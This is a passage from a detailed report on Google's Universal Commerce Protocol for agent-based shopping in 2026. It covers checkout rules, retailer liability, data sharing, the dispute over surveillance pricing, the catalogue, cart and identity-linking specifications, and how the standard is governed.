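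This is hard to reconcile with the launch post, in which Handa and Gupta wrote of UCP's payments that "Every authorization is backed by cryptographic proof of user consent". That is true only when both sides use the optional extension. Otherwise, the retailer has a valid payment and the platform's assurance that the shopper approved it.

Google needs mandates less when the shopper is present. According to AP2's own specification, an ordinary checkout can often replace them when the shopper approves the final order directly. Mandates matter more when an agent places orders alone, which UCP allows only with the extension.

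## January to June 2026: buying on Google with the retailer as seller

UCP is an open standard, but a retailer that publishes a profile can sell through Google only if Google selects it. Google also excludes many kinds of products and takes payment only through Google Pay. Another platform that uses UCP could set different conditions.

Etsy and Wayfair were the first retailers to offer the checkout, and search specialists had found working "Buy" buttons by 12 February 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout*, although the site's own reporter couldn't see one yet. PPC Land (2026) later wrote that Target and Walmart had switched on the checkout on 11 January, but in February neither retailer had it yet. The checkout may also have reached Gemini's mobile app later than the web version, since Google told retailers in April that UCP was available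 in Gemini on the web, with the app "coming soon".

### Getting products ready

A retailer starts in Merchant Center. According to Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, the account must be in good standing and have products that Google has approved for free listings, which are unpaid product results.

The retailer then enters its return policy, because the checkout screen refers to it. The entry includes the cost of a return, the time limit and a link to the full terms. Google's *Set up your return policies for Shopping ads and free listings* says the policy should match the one on the retailer's own site and cover shoppers who simply change their minds. The retailer must also give a customer service website, email address or phone number, which Google uses for a "Contact Merchant" link on the order confirmation page.

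Next, the retailer marks the products it wants to sell this way. Here is what the imaginary luggage shop might put in its product feed for one suitcase:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | `suitcase-blue` | Identifies the product |
| `checkout_eligibility`, inside `native_commerce` | `TRUE` | Allows purchases on Google |
| `notice_type`, inside `consumer_notice` | `prop_65` | Gives the kind of warning |
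| `notice_message`, inside `consumer_notice` | Up to 1,000 characters of text | Supplies the wording |

Google treats a product as ineligible for purchase on Google if the retailer leaves out the `native_commerce` attribute, so a retailer can start by adding it to only a few products. Some products also need a legal warning, such as the one California's Proposition 65 requires for certain harmful chemicals. Google shows the warning on the checkout screen, but the retailer has to know which products need one.

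The ID in the feed must also match the one in the retailer's checkout system. If the suitcase's ID in that system is `SC-1042`, the retailer puts that ID in the `merchant_item_id` field, and Google uses it when it opens a checkout session.

By December, Google had added a way to describe sizes and colours, because gaps in this data can make the checkout button disappear. Cart transfer came later and, unlike checkout, includes approved products unless the retailer excludes them.

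Google doesn't allow the following in its checkout:

- subscriptions, and payment plans that the retailer requires
- engraved or otherwise personalised goods
- used, refurbished and final-sale goods
- pre-orders
- goods that need freight delivery, installation or an extra contract, such as a warranty
- alcohol, tobacco and other products that require an ID check
- most services, rentals and virtual goods

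Shopify had argued for UCP with examples such as subscriptions, final sales and furniture that needs a delivery date. Google's checkout excludes the first two, and any furniture that needs freight delivery or installation. This is a sensible way to start, since a quick "Buy" button is better suited to simple purchases. But Google's early sales therefore provide little evidence about the difficult purchases that Shopify used to justify a new standard.

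### Building first, then waiting for Google

Retailers need a payment service provider that can process Google Pay tokens. Google's FAQ for retailers says they don't have to offer Google Pay on their own websites. But they need an account in Google's payments console, according to the July version of Google's help page on UCP. The only payment method listed on that page is cards saved in Google Wallet, although in January Google had promised to add PayPal "soon".

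In April, Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* gave three steps:

1. Build the connection described in Google's developer guide.
2. Fill in the interest form.
3. Wait for Google to select the retailer.

Google then gave selected retailers access to a test environment for their profile, identity linking and checkout. Retailers bore the risk, because they had to do most of the work before they knew whether Google would accept them. Google published its requirements but did not explain how it would choose among retailers that met them.

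Retailers whose shops run on another company's software could avoid some of this work, and Google told them to ask that company about its plans. In June, Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* still described an early access programme for selected retailers. In October, Google was still selecting which retailers could join, as Rijo reported in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (2026).

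### From a question to an order

With UCP, the shopper stays on Google. Shoppers could confuse this with two earlier Google features. One is a checkout button that takes the shopper to the retailer's website, and the other is the agentic checkout of November 2025, which sends an agent there.

Suppose a shopper asks Gemini to compare carry-on suitcases by weight, material and price, which is one of the sample questions in Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*. The purchase then goes like this:

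1. Gemini finds and compares suitcases. Some have a "Buy" button.
2. The shopper selects "Buy". Some retailers also let them link a loyalty account at this point.
3. Google fills in the address and payment method that the shopper has saved. If the shopper changes the address, the retailer's system recalculates shipping and tax.
4. The shopper reviews the order, accepts the retailer's terms and selects "Pay with GPay".
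5. The retailer emails a confirmation, and the order appears in the "My orders" section of the shopper's Google account.

The shopper has to be at least 18 and signed in to Google. In early tests, people who weren't signed in didn't see the button, according to The Keyword.

Gemini helps choose the suitcase, but the shopper decides to buy it and confirms the payment, so Gemini does less than the word "agent" might suggest. Once the shopper decides to buy, the process is much like an ordinary checkout with the form already filled in.

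Things can also go wrong after the shopper pays. If Gemini shows "Something went wrong", Google tells the shopper to check "My orders" and then look for an email from the retailer. If neither shows the order, the purchase failed, and the shopper can buy from the retailer's website instead. But Google warns that the email may take some time, without saying how long, and a shopper who buys again before it arrives could end up with two suitcases. UCP's idempotency key can't prevent this, because the second purchase is a separate order on the retailer's own site.

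Deleting an order from "My orders" only removes it from the list. The retailer will still ship the suitcase.

### What the retailer answers for

Google promises that the retailer remains the seller of record, but it doesn't list all the duties this involves in one place. Its FAQ and help pages cover some, while the law and the card networks' rules determine others.

**Contract of sale.** The retailer's terms and conditions apply, as they do on its own website. In its FAQ, Google says it displays these terms and requires the shopper to accept them. It doesn't say when the sale becomes binding, which depends on contract law and the retailer's terms. Some retailers, for example, accept an order only when they ship it.

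The retailer's system supplies the price and the total. Google prohibits retailers from showing a higher price on Google than on their own sites.

**Tax.** Google expects the retailer's system to calculate the tax and update it if the address changes. The FAQ doesn't cover who pays that tax to the government. The seller normally does, but most US states make online marketplaces collect sales tax for their sellers. Whether such a law could apply to Google's checkout depends on how the state defines a marketplace, not on what Google calls the retailer.

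The retailer ships the order and has to check that it can deliver to the address. Google doesn't block foreign addresses. If a shop that delivers only within the United States receives an address in Toronto, its system must return the error `address_undeliverable` and mark its severity as recoverable. Google then asks the shopper for another address. If the retailer's system uses the wrong severity, the shopper sees an error screen and can't complete the purchase.

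Google sends shoppers to the retailer for **refunds and customer service**, as with its earlier agentic checkout. The retailer's return policy and the shopper's rights under consumer law apply. This works well if the retailer sent the wrong suitcase. But if Gemini wrongly described the suitcase as waterproof, the retailer would have to deal with a complaint about a description it didn't write. Google doesn't explain in its FAQ who would pay for that return.

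**Fraud and chargebacks.** The FAQ doesn't mention chargebacks. UCP's documentation, as quoted by PPC Land, gives the retailer "financial liability and ownership of the order", but the card networks' rules determine who loses money on a particular payment. Google's checkout uses only `PAN_ONLY` payments, even if the retailer also lists `CRYPTOGRAM_3DS`, which adds a one-time cryptographic code. That code can move the cost of some fraud from the retailer to the card issuer, so retailers may carry more risk without it.

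### Who gets the shopper's data

In the FAQ, Google tells retailers that they keep "full ownership" of their customer relationships and data, but this doesn't mean that only the retailer has the data.

| Data | What the retailer gets | What Google has |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email and delivery address | The details it needs for the order | The details saved in the shopper's account |
| Items, total and order status | Its own order record | A copy in "My orders" |
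| Payment details | An encrypted payload for its payment service provider | The card saved in Google Wallet |
| The shopper's questions and the products they compared | Nothing that Google promises in its FAQ | The conversation or search on its own service |

Google keeps the order data indefinitely unless the shopper asks Google to delete it. The retailer follows its own policy, which might require it to keep financial records for seven years. A shopper who wants to delete every record of a purchase would therefore have to contact both companies, and the retailer might have to refuse.

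Retailers can use a customer's details for marketing under the same privacy and consent rules as for a direct purchase. But Google's checkout lacked the email sign-up box that retailers' own checkouts usually have, even though UCP already had an extension for recording the customer's choice. Google was planning to add a box in "a future update", and its FAQ still had the same wording in November.

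Early on, Search Engine Journal listed three open questions for retailers: whether they could limit checkout to certain products, whether they could tell Google's orders from their own, and what data they would get back. Retailers can limit checkout with the `native_commerce` attribute, and they can identify orders from Google by the API they arrive through and the headers on each request. The question about data is only partly answered, because order data don't show how the shopper decided to buy.

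PPC Land argues that retailers also lose sight of abandoned purchases. If an agent considers three shops and buys from one, the other two may never know that they lost a sale. This is true when Gemini compares products from feeds. But once Google opens a checkout session, the retailer has a record of it and can tell if it expired without an order. The retailer can't tell whether the shopper disliked the shipping cost, bought elsewhere or left for another reason.

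### Whether the retailer keeps the customer

Retailers keep the legal relationship with the customer. They have the order, send the parcel and handle the return. Their commercial relationship with the customer is less secure, because Google controls which products the shopper sees, how they are ranked, and what the checkout looks like.

Google says in the FAQ that native checkout doesn't affect a product's ranking. (OpenAI counted Instant Checkout as a factor when several retailers sold the same product.) But products with native checkout get a "Buy" button, and shoppers might prefer them even if they appear lower down. In May, PPC Land pointed out that Google didn't explain on its help page for retailers which eligible listings would show an active button, or which retailer would come first when several sold the same product.

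On its own checkout page, the luggage shop can also offer a matching wash bag, explain its loyalty scheme or ask the shopper to create an account. In native checkout, Google designs the screen, and a retailer needs Google's approval to use embedded checkout instead.

After the purchase, the shopper can check the order on Google and may start there again next time. If Gemini then recommends a competitor, the luggage shop may not be allowed to email the shopper an offer, even though it has the address. Linked loyalty accounts help by giving the shopper a reason to choose the same retailer again.

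The checkout may still be worthwhile for retailers. Some shoppers would never have found the luggage shop without Google, and others would have given up when asked to type in their address. Whether retailers gain overall depends on how many of these sales would have happened on their own sites anyway, and on how often the new customers come back and to which site. "You keep the customer" is accurate in that the retailer owns the order, but the customer may not go to the retailer's own site for the next one.

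### The dispute over personalised prices

On the day Google announced UCP, Lindsay Owens, executive director of the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, warned on X that the plan included "personalized upselling". Shopifreaks' *Google denies that it will use Universal Commerce Protocol for "surveillance pricing"* (2026) quotes her description of this as "Analyzing your chat data and using it to overcharge you". In further posts, she argued that combining search history, AI conversations and retailers' data could lead to surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses data about a person to set the price they pay. PPC Land dates the posts to 11 and 12 January.

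Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can’t Raise Prices* links the criticism to UCP's public roadmap, which listed "cross-sell and upsell modules" with recommendations "based on user context". Handa and Gupta's launch post also mentioned "dynamic pricing". That term can mean prices set for each shopper, or prices that change with demand or stock but are the same for everyone.

Google replied on 13 January that it prohibits retailers from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites. It said "upselling" meant showing shoppers premium options, not overcharging them. It also said that Direct Offers, a pilot in which retailers advertise special discounts in AI Mode, "cannot be used to raise prices". Business Agent, Google's chat assistant for retailers, can't change prices based on an individual's data either, according to a statement to TechCrunch that Storyboard18 reported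 in *Google’s AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of ‘surveillance pricing’* (2026).

Google's reply answers the claim that shoppers would pay more on Google than on the retailer's site, but it doesn't rule out different prices for different people. In Direct Offers, the retailer sets up the discount, and Srinivasan explains that Google uses AI to decide when to show it. If a rug costs $500 on the retailer's site and one shopper gets a 20% offer, that shopper pays $400 while another pays $500. The retailer has followed Google's rule because neither shopper pays more than the price on the site, but the second might still feel overcharged.

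Google's price rule doesn't apply to upselling. If Gemini persuades someone to buy a $300 suitcase instead of a $200 one, the shopper spends more even though no one raised a price. The recommendation could be good advice or a sales trick, depending on what the shopper needs and whose interests it serves.

The January release had no upselling function, so Owens was warning about plans, not an existing feature. But UCP doesn't require retailers to charge everyone the same price. The retailer's system returns the price, and it may have information that identifies the shopper. In Google's flower-shop demonstration, the first request contains John Doe's name and email address. The shop could look him up, find that he always buys roses in a hurry and charge him $38 instead of $35. Google's policy would forbid this if the shop's website showed $35. On another platform, whether the shop could do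 this would depend on that platform's rules and the law.

Senator Elizabeth Warren shared Owens's posts and then wrote to Sundar Pichai. eWeek's *Senator Seeks Answers on Google’s Role in AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) dates the letter to 3 February. Her office lists her questions in *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google’s New AI Shopping Partnerships* (2026). She asked what data Google would share with retailers, how that would affect prices and offers, and whether users would know when Google was upselling them. She also asked how users could opt out and whether Google would favour its partners' products. She gave Google until 17 February to answer.

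Parts of the release are not fully supported by the documents behind the dispute. According to the release, Google has "admitted" it will use sensitive data to help retailers upsell. The roadmap mentioned only "user context", which isn't an admission, though the phrase is vague enough to include sensitive data.

The release also describes UCP as connecting AI agents "at different retailers", and Warren worried that such agents might raise prices together. UCP connects a platform with a retailer, not retailers with each other, so it doesn't create a channel for them to coordinate prices. Her concern still has some basis, because pricing software can push prices up without direct contact between competitors.

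Her point about consent is harder to dismiss. She objected that Google planned to hide shoppers' choices about which retailer data they share. In Gemini, a shopper who links a retailer account now sees permissions for Google to view loyalty information and manage orders, and has to agree before the link works. Google's instructions don't mention a way to accept one permission and refuse the other, so shoppers may have to accept both or leave the account unlinked.

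### Ordinary search results, Australia, Canada and the UK

Until May, the "Buy" button appeared only in AI Mode and Gemini. On 5 May, search researcher Brodie Clark found it in Google's ordinary results, on a free listing from Wayfair. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands UCP Checkout To Main Search Results* (2026) confirmed this the next day. PPC Land knew of no other retailer with the button in ordinary results at the time.

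Far more people use ordinary search than AI Mode, so this was potentially a bigger step than adding another AI feature. It also put the button closer to Google's main business, advertising. Clark's screenshot showed paid ads directly above the free listings, so a retailer could build the UCP connection, get a free "Buy" button and still appear below a competitor's ad.

On 20 May, Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) announced that the checkout would reach Canada and Australia "in the coming months", and the UK later. PPC Land noted that it had until then operated only in the United States. Google also promised checkout from YouTube ads and payment in instalments through Affirm and Klarna. It previewed Universal Cart, which reached US shoppers in October.

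Australian reports disagreed about whether Google's checkout had launched there. On 18 June, ChannelNews reported in *Google Taps Aussie Retailers For AI Shopping Checkout Push* that it would "soon launch" with Adore Beauty, Bunnings, Kogan Group, Petbarn and The Iconic. A day later, Kelly (2026) wrote in *The Iconic, Kogan test Google’s agentic AI checkout* that it had launched and that the same five companies were trialling it. Both reported that shoppers could buy only one item at a time, the same limit Instant Checkout had at first.

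A limited trial would fit both accounts. In April, Google's help page for retailers covered only products in the United States. By July, Google had added Canada and Australia, but it still wrote that retailers "may see this checkout experience soon". The help page for shoppers still mentioned only US retailers in October and included Australia by 1 December, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India*. Help pages can lag behind a product, so some Australians may well have bought things this way in June, but it is unlikely that most could.

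The first large retailer to sign up in Canada was Loblaw, which owns supermarkets and the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart. It planned to sell health, beauty and clothing products, according to Path to Purchase Institute's *Loblaw, Google Partner to Offer Canadians Conversational AI Shopping*. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*, did not report the expansion to Canadian shoppers until November.

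| Country | What Google announced | Status at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Soon", on 11 January | Live with selected retailers since February |
| Australia | "In the coming months", on 20 May | Probably a limited trial, for single items |
| Canada | "In the coming months", on 20 May | Announced; expansion reported in November |
| United Kingdom | "Later", on 20 May | Announced; eligible retailers on Google's help page by December |

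## March and April 2026: product search, carts and customer accounts join the standard

Google could launch its checkout without product search in UCP because retailers already sent it product feeds. Under the January release, an agent from a company without feeds could buy a suitcase if it knew the retailer's ID for it, but had no standard way to find the suitcase. According to *UCP v2026-04-08 Spec Update* (Fisher, 2026), agents had to rely on web pages or on interfaces built for particular shopping platforms. The release also had no place to keep items the shopper was still considering, other than a checkout session.

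On 19 March, Google announced a catalogue, a cart and identity linking as optional capabilities (Gupta, 2026, *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates*). Identity linking had been in the standard since January, but its design was about to change. The catalogue and cart became official on 8 April with release 2026-04-08 (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026, *Announcements*).

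### Searching one shop

The catalogue consists of two capabilities, search and lookup, and a retailer can support one without the other. Karkusha (2026), in *UCP April 2026*, lists the requests they add:

| What the platform wants | Web request | MCP tool |
|---|---|---|
| Find products | `POST /catalog/search` | `search_catalog` |
| Check several known products | `POST /catalog/lookup` | `lookup_catalog` |
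| See one product in detail | `POST /catalog/product` | `get_product` |

A search can combine free text, such as "carry-on suitcase", with categories and a price range. The text is optional, so an agent can ask for everything in the luggage category under $250. The shop's system returns ten results at a time by default, with a marker for fetching the next page.

Lookup is for products the platform already knows, perhaps from a saved list. Under UCP's *Catalog Lookup Capability*, retailers must accept product and variant IDs, and can also accept other identifiers, such as stock codes. A variant is the version of a product that the shopper actually buys. Here is what the imaginary luggage shop might return for a suitcase in two colours, without the descriptions:

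```json
{
  "id": "prod_carry_on",
  "title": "Carry-On Suitcase",
  "price_range": {
    "min": { "amount": 22000, "currency": "USD" },
    "max": { "amount": 24000, "currency": "USD" }
  },
  "variants": [
    { "id": "SC-1042", "title": "Blue",
      "price": { "amount": 22000, "currency": "USD" },
      "availability": { "available": true } },
    { "id": "SC-1043", "title": "Red",
      "price": { "amount": 24000, "currency": "USD" },
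      "availability": { "available": false } }
  ]
}
```

To buy the blue suitcase, the platform puts its variant ID, `SC-1042`, in the checkout request. The shop's system labels the result of looking up that ID an `exact` match. If the platform looks up the product ID `prod_carry_on` instead, the shop's system chooses a variant to represent the product and labels it `featured`. If that variant is the blue suitcase, an agent that ignores the label could order it for someone who never mentioned a colour.

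The results can also include pictures, ratings, barcodes and the price before a discount. Since August, they can include return and warranty terms, so an agent can compare those terms before the shopper picks a product.

### When the feed has the wrong price

Google's copy of a product feed can be hours old, whereas a catalogue query goes to the retailer's own system and returns the current details. Suppose the luggage shop ends a sale at 10:00, two hours after sending its feed:

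| Time | Source | Price of the blue suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Product feed | $200 |
| 11:00 | Catalogue lookup | $220 |
| 11:05 | Checkout session | $220 |

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Capability* states that even live catalogue prices are "not transactional commitments — checkout is authoritative". If the shop had raised the suitcase's price from $200 to $230 at 11:02, the checkout would show $230. The agent should then point out the increase, because the shopper might not notice it on the final screen. Consumer law, not UCP, determines whether the shop must honour the $200 it advertised.

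Google still needs product feeds as well as live queries. A UCP search normally covers one retailer, so comparing suitcases from 1,000 shops would take 1,000 requests. With feeds, Google can compare them in its own index. Gupta describes the catalogue as a way to get selected details "where necessary", which suggests Google would find products through feeds and use live queries to check them.

Shopify's *Global Catalog extension* offers another solution by letting a platform use the same UCP tools to search products from both Shopify merchants and shops outside Shopify. This is convenient for a small agent company, but it gives Shopify some influence over which products appear, as Google has in its own search results.

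A price in the results may apply only to one session, for example because the shopper is a member, so UCP recommends that platforms check it again before using it in another.

### Keeping a cart

A cart is for a shopper who is still deciding. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Cart Capability* compares it with a checkout session:

| | Cart | Checkout session |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collecting and comparing items | Buying them |
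| Payment | None | Required |
| Status | Exists or doesn't | Several, from `incomplete` to `completed` |
| Totals | Estimates | Final prices |

The platform can create, read, update or cancel a cart, but can't place an order from it. As with a checkout session, an update replaces the whole cart. The retailer's system can leave delivery costs out of the estimate until it has an address. It can also set an expiry time for the cart, after which requests for it return `not_found`.

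Each cart belongs to one retailer, so an agent shopping at three retailers needs three carts and, eventually, three checkouts. Google's own cart for shoppers, which launched in the autumn, is a separate product.

To start a purchase, the platform sends the cart's ID in the request that creates the checkout session. The retailer's system copies from the cart into the checkout the items, the buyer's details and any context about the shopper. If the request contains a different list of items, the retailer's system must ignore that list. For example, if the cart holds two suitcases and the request lists one, the checkout starts with two.

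If the platform sends the cart's ID twice, perhaps after losing its connection, the retailer's system must return the checkout it has already opened, provided that checkout is still unfinished. Karkusha omits this condition when he writes that the same cart always leads to the same checkout.

While the checkout is open, the retailer's system should copy relevant changes back to the cart. If the shopper removes one of two suitcases at checkout and returns to browsing, the cart should also contain only one. UCP doesn't cover changes in the other direction, such as when the shopper adds a wash bag to the cart after checkout has started. Converting the cart again would return the existing checkout, possibly without the wash bag, so adding the bag directly to the checkout is safer.

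Retailers should also provide a link to the cart, which a shopper could send to whoever is paying. UCP's documentation still has a "TODO" note about whether this link should open the cart or the checkout, so platforms should expect either.

### Linking a shopper's account

A shopper doesn't need an account at the retailer to use these functions. In Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability*, there are three levels of access:

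| Level | What the platform presents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Nothing | Browsing a public catalogue |
| Agent | Its own credentials | Creating a cart or buying as a guest |
| Shopper | Its own credentials and the shopper's access token | Seeing saved addresses and past orders |

Identity linking takes the platform from the second level to the third. It uses OAuth 2.0 and works like this:

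1. The platform reads a public file that gives the addresses of the retailer's login page and related services.
2. It creates a secret and sends the shopper to the login page with a hash of that secret and a list of the permissions it wants.
3. The shopper logs in with the retailer and approves the permissions.
4. The retailer's system sends the shopper back to the platform with a one-time code. The platform checks that the code came from the right retailer.
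5. The platform sends the code and the original secret to the retailer's system, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 2. If they match, it returns an access token.
6. The platform includes the access token in later requests for that shopper.

Someone who intercepts the code in step 4 can't exchange it for an access token without the secret. This protection, known as PKCE, is mandatory under the current release, but Google's *Identity Linking* only "highly" recommends it to retailers. A retailer could therefore meet Google's requirements and still fail to connect with another platform that follows UCP exactly.

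OAuth calls the permissions "scopes". For example, `dev.ucp.shopping.order:read` lets the platform see orders, while `dev.ucp.shopping.order:manage` covers changes such as cancellations and returns. The retailer decides which actions need a login. A consumer shop may let anyone search its catalogue, while a wholesaler may require a login before it shows any prices. Retailers can also set extra conditions, such as requiring a recent login before the platform can cancel an order.

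The platform can request only permissions it intends to use. If it later needs another, the retailer's system returns `insufficient_scope`, and the platform asks the shopper for the missing permission without starting again. If the action requires a login and the shopper hasn't linked an account, the error is `identity_required`. The message `identity_optional` means the request worked but the shopper could get something better by logging in, such as a member price.

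### What the shopper gains, and how to undo it

Suppose the luggage shop offers members the $220 suitcase for $200 with free shipping. An agent without access to the shopper's account gets the ordinary price. If the shopper has linked their account, the shop's system can return the member price, and the agent can also use saved addresses or find out when the shopper last bought a suitcase.

Fisher reports that proposed loyalty functions missed the April release, but the August release has a standard field for the shopper's membership and lets retailers return saved payment methods.

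The platform also gains data, because an order history can include things the shopper bought on the retailer's own site long before using an agent. UCP recommends that retailers return only the stored data needed for the current transaction, but a shopper who approves access to past orders may still reveal a good deal to Google.

When a shopper unlinks their account on the platform, the platform must tell the retailer's system to revoke its access. Platforms often hold a longer-lasting refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token must also cancel every access token that came from it. If the shopper removes the link at the retailer instead, UCP recommends a standard way to notify the platform but doesn't require it. Revoking access stops further requests but doesn't erase information the platform has already received.

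### A redesign that blocked guest checkout

The January version of *Identity Linking Capability* (2026) had one permission, `ucp:scopes:checkout_session`, which covered every checkout action, so a platform couldn't ask to see a session without also asking for permission to complete it. It didn't require PKCE and only encouraged platforms to revoke access when a shopper unlinked an account.

On 18 March, UCP's developers adopted a redesign with narrower permissions, but a bug in its new negotiation rules could remove checkout if the two sides didn't both support identity linking. People without linked accounts then couldn't buy anything. The developers withdrew the redesign before the April release.

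On 12 April, Google's Handa (username amithanda) proposed a replacement in *feat!: identity linking OAuth 2.0 foundation with capability-driven scopes* (2026). It separated account linking from negotiation, so a missing account could no longer make checkout unavailable. Shopify's Grigorik argued that retailers also needed to set rules for each permission, which the final design allows. For example, a shop might leave search open but require a login for its VIP products.

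The developers planned to add the replacement to the already published April release, and Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability* (2026) now contains the new design under the date 2026-04-08. The protocol uses dates to establish compatibility, but a retailer that followed the documentation on 9 April and a platform that followed it in June could list the same version and expect different permissions.

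The August release added a login shortcut for shoppers who use many shops. A retailer can name outside identity providers it trusts. If the shopper has already linked the platform with one of them, the platform can get a short-lived signed statement from that provider and exchange it for the retailer's own access token. The shopper doesn't have to visit another login page, but also doesn't see the retailer's consent screen, so it matters that the platform explains what it is sharing. UCP recommends offering a choice of providers and showing whose identity information the retailer will receive, but doesn't require either.

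### What a platform can say about the shopper

When people visit the luggage shop's website, the shop can see their IP address and browser. If they shop through an agent, the shop sees the platform's servers instead. The April release lets platforms supply some of the missing information in two fields, context and signals, from the first product search onwards.

| | Context | Signals |
|---|---|---|
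| Typical contents | Country, postcode, language, currency, what the shopper wants | IP address, browser details |
| Purpose | Relevant products and local prices | Approving orders, limiting requests and preventing abuse |
| Reliability | A hint, which may be wrong | Something the platform observed or a third party can verify |

Context can also include claims about benefits, such as student status, so a shopper may see a provisional discount as early as the product search. A postcode can help estimate shipping until the shopper provides a full address.

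According to the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference*, context should not identify the shopper, and the platform can reveal it gradually. It might send only the country for a search and add the postcode when the shopper wants a delivery estimate. Claims about benefits must not identify anyone. But context has a free-text field for the shopper's intent, with "looking for a gift under $50" as an example. An agent could easily write something more personal there, such as "needs a suitcase for a parent's funeral tomorrow".

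This field is also relevant to the dispute over personalised prices. Its stated purpose is relevance, recommendations and personalisation, but nothing in its definition prevents a shop from using it to charge more when the shopper is in a hurry.

Signals can't contain the shopper's own claims. Grigorik's proposal, *feat: signals for authorization & abuse*, lets retailers use their replies to ask for particular signals. Karkusha suggests a shop could use signals to slow down suspicious product searches before anyone tries to pay.

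Sending the data can be difficult. In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a developer on Shopify's forum describes trying three ways to send the shopper's IP address. Shopify's system rejected the purchase each time because the address was missing. The developer also asks what to send when an agent buys something while the shopper has no browser open. In that case, the IP address may describe only the agent's server, which would make it less useful as evidence about the shopper.

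### What the April release broke

UCP's developers mark a breaking change with an exclamation mark in the title of the proposal. Fisher lists six for this release, while Karkusha counts five. The difference is probably the withdrawal of the March redesign, which appears in Fisher's list but had never been part of a release. The other five are:

| Change | Effect on older software |
|---|---|
| Totals can be negative | Discounts are now negative numbers |
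| Orders must state a currency | An order without one fails validation |
| Order records have a new structure | For example, `amount` becomes `totals` in refunds and other adjustments |
| Embedded checkout reports errors differently | Software has to look in `result`, not `error` |
| `signals` replaces `risk_signals` | Software should switch, but the old field still works |

The first change fixed a contradiction in the old rules, which, Karkusha explains, required a discount to be both negative and not negative. The fix could still cause errors in software that subtracted discounts itself. For the $35 bouquet, such software would now calculate 3500 − (−350) = 3850 cents, raising the price instead of lowering it.

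The release also introduced a common way to sign requests and replies, and moved the public keys in a profile from inside the `ucp` object to beside it. Software that looked only inside `ucp` would not find them. To ease the transition, retailers can keep a separate profile for each older version and link to it from a new field, `supported_versions`.

Most shops probably didn't have to do this work themselves. *The State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) found two stores on the new release on 13 April and 3,988 four days later, which suggests that a company that runs many shops updated them. Agent developers had less help. Shopify announced on 22 April, in *Storefront Catalog MCP now implements UCP* (2026), that its existing product search tools would switch to UCP's format and that developers had until 30 May to adapt.

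## April to September 2026: competitors join, and other agent standards develop alongside

When Google launched UCP in January, Amazon was not on the list of partners. On 24 April, Amazon joined the council that decides what goes into the standard, along with Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) described the industry as "converging on UCP as the single open standard for agentic commerce". But joining the council doesn't commit a company to using UCP, and Stripe also helps run ACP, the standard behind ChatGPT's Instant Checkout.

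### Who controls UCP

The Tech Council reviews changes to the specification. The Governing Council owns UCP's assets, and it can add or remove Tech Council members and veto their decisions.

Under the original rules in Universal Commerce Protocol's *Governance*, Google and Shopify each had four of the Tech Council's 12 seats, so together they could pass anything. The council now has 16 seats. According to *UCP Tech Council expands*, an article from a service that checks shops' UCP profiles, Google and Shopify still have four each, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Stripe, Etsy, Target and Wayfair have one each. Ten companies therefore hold the 16 seats, although Rijo counts them as ten of the 16 seats. Walmart co-developed UCP but has no seat.

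A majority is nine of the 16 votes. If Google and Shopify agree, they need one more vote, and the other eight companies can't pass anything against them.

The Governing Council originally had one vote for Google, one for Shopify and one for an elected member. The elected seat was vacant for the first year and Google cast its vote, so Google had two of the three votes. On 28 April, Stripe joined Google and Shopify as a permanent member, and UCP added two more elected seats. How much this weakens Google's position depends on who fills those seats and who casts their votes while they are vacant.

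Over the summer, Universal Commerce Protocol formed three more technical councils:

| Council | Formed | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 16 July | Block (which owns Square), DoorDash, Google, Toast, Uber Eats |
| Lodging | 11 August | Amadeus, Booking.com, Expedia, Google, Hilton, Marriott, Trip.com |
| Payments | 2 September | Adyen, Ant International, Coinbase, Global Payments, Google, PayPal, Shopify, Stripe |

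Each council governs the official capabilities in its own field. Google is the only company on every council. The lodging council includes both hotel chains and the booking sites that compete with them for reservations, which should make it harder to write rules that suit only one side. Visa and Mastercard endorsed UCP but have no seat on the payments council.

### How a change gets into the standard

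Anyone who signs a contributor agreement can propose a change. The governance rules, which date from before the April expansion, treat small and large changes differently:

- A bug fix or a correction to the documentation goes through after one business day if nobody blocks it.
- An ordinary change needs five business days without objections and the approval of one maintainer, a reviewer whom the Tech Council appoints. If someone objects, the contributors have three business days to settle it. A maintainer can eventually decide.
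- A new capability or a change to UCP's basic design needs a written proposal and a majority of the Tech Council.
- A breaking change needs a majority of the Governing Council, with every member present or represented.

The rules also recommend trying a new feature as an extension first. If enough companies use it, UCP can adopt it.

According to the Tech Council's published minutes, account linking took up more discussion than any other topic between 6 March and 17 April. The council also cut a loyalty proposal down to basic uses to ship it sooner, and described returns as an "incredibly complicated domain". Engineers from Meta and Microsoft were already submitting changes to the documentation a week before their companies got seats.

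### How neutral is it?

UCP is neutral in the sense that any company can use it, change its own copy or publish extensions without asking Google. Control of the official version is less neutral. In another version of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Governance*, the founders' Tech Council members elect the outside members, so Google and Shopify would choose the people who are supposed to balance them.

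Google also holds the ucp.dev domain on the Governing Council's behalf. Platforms check that official schemas come from that domain, so a group that disagreed with the founders could copy the specification, but it would have to publish new capabilities under another name and persuade platforms to recognise them.

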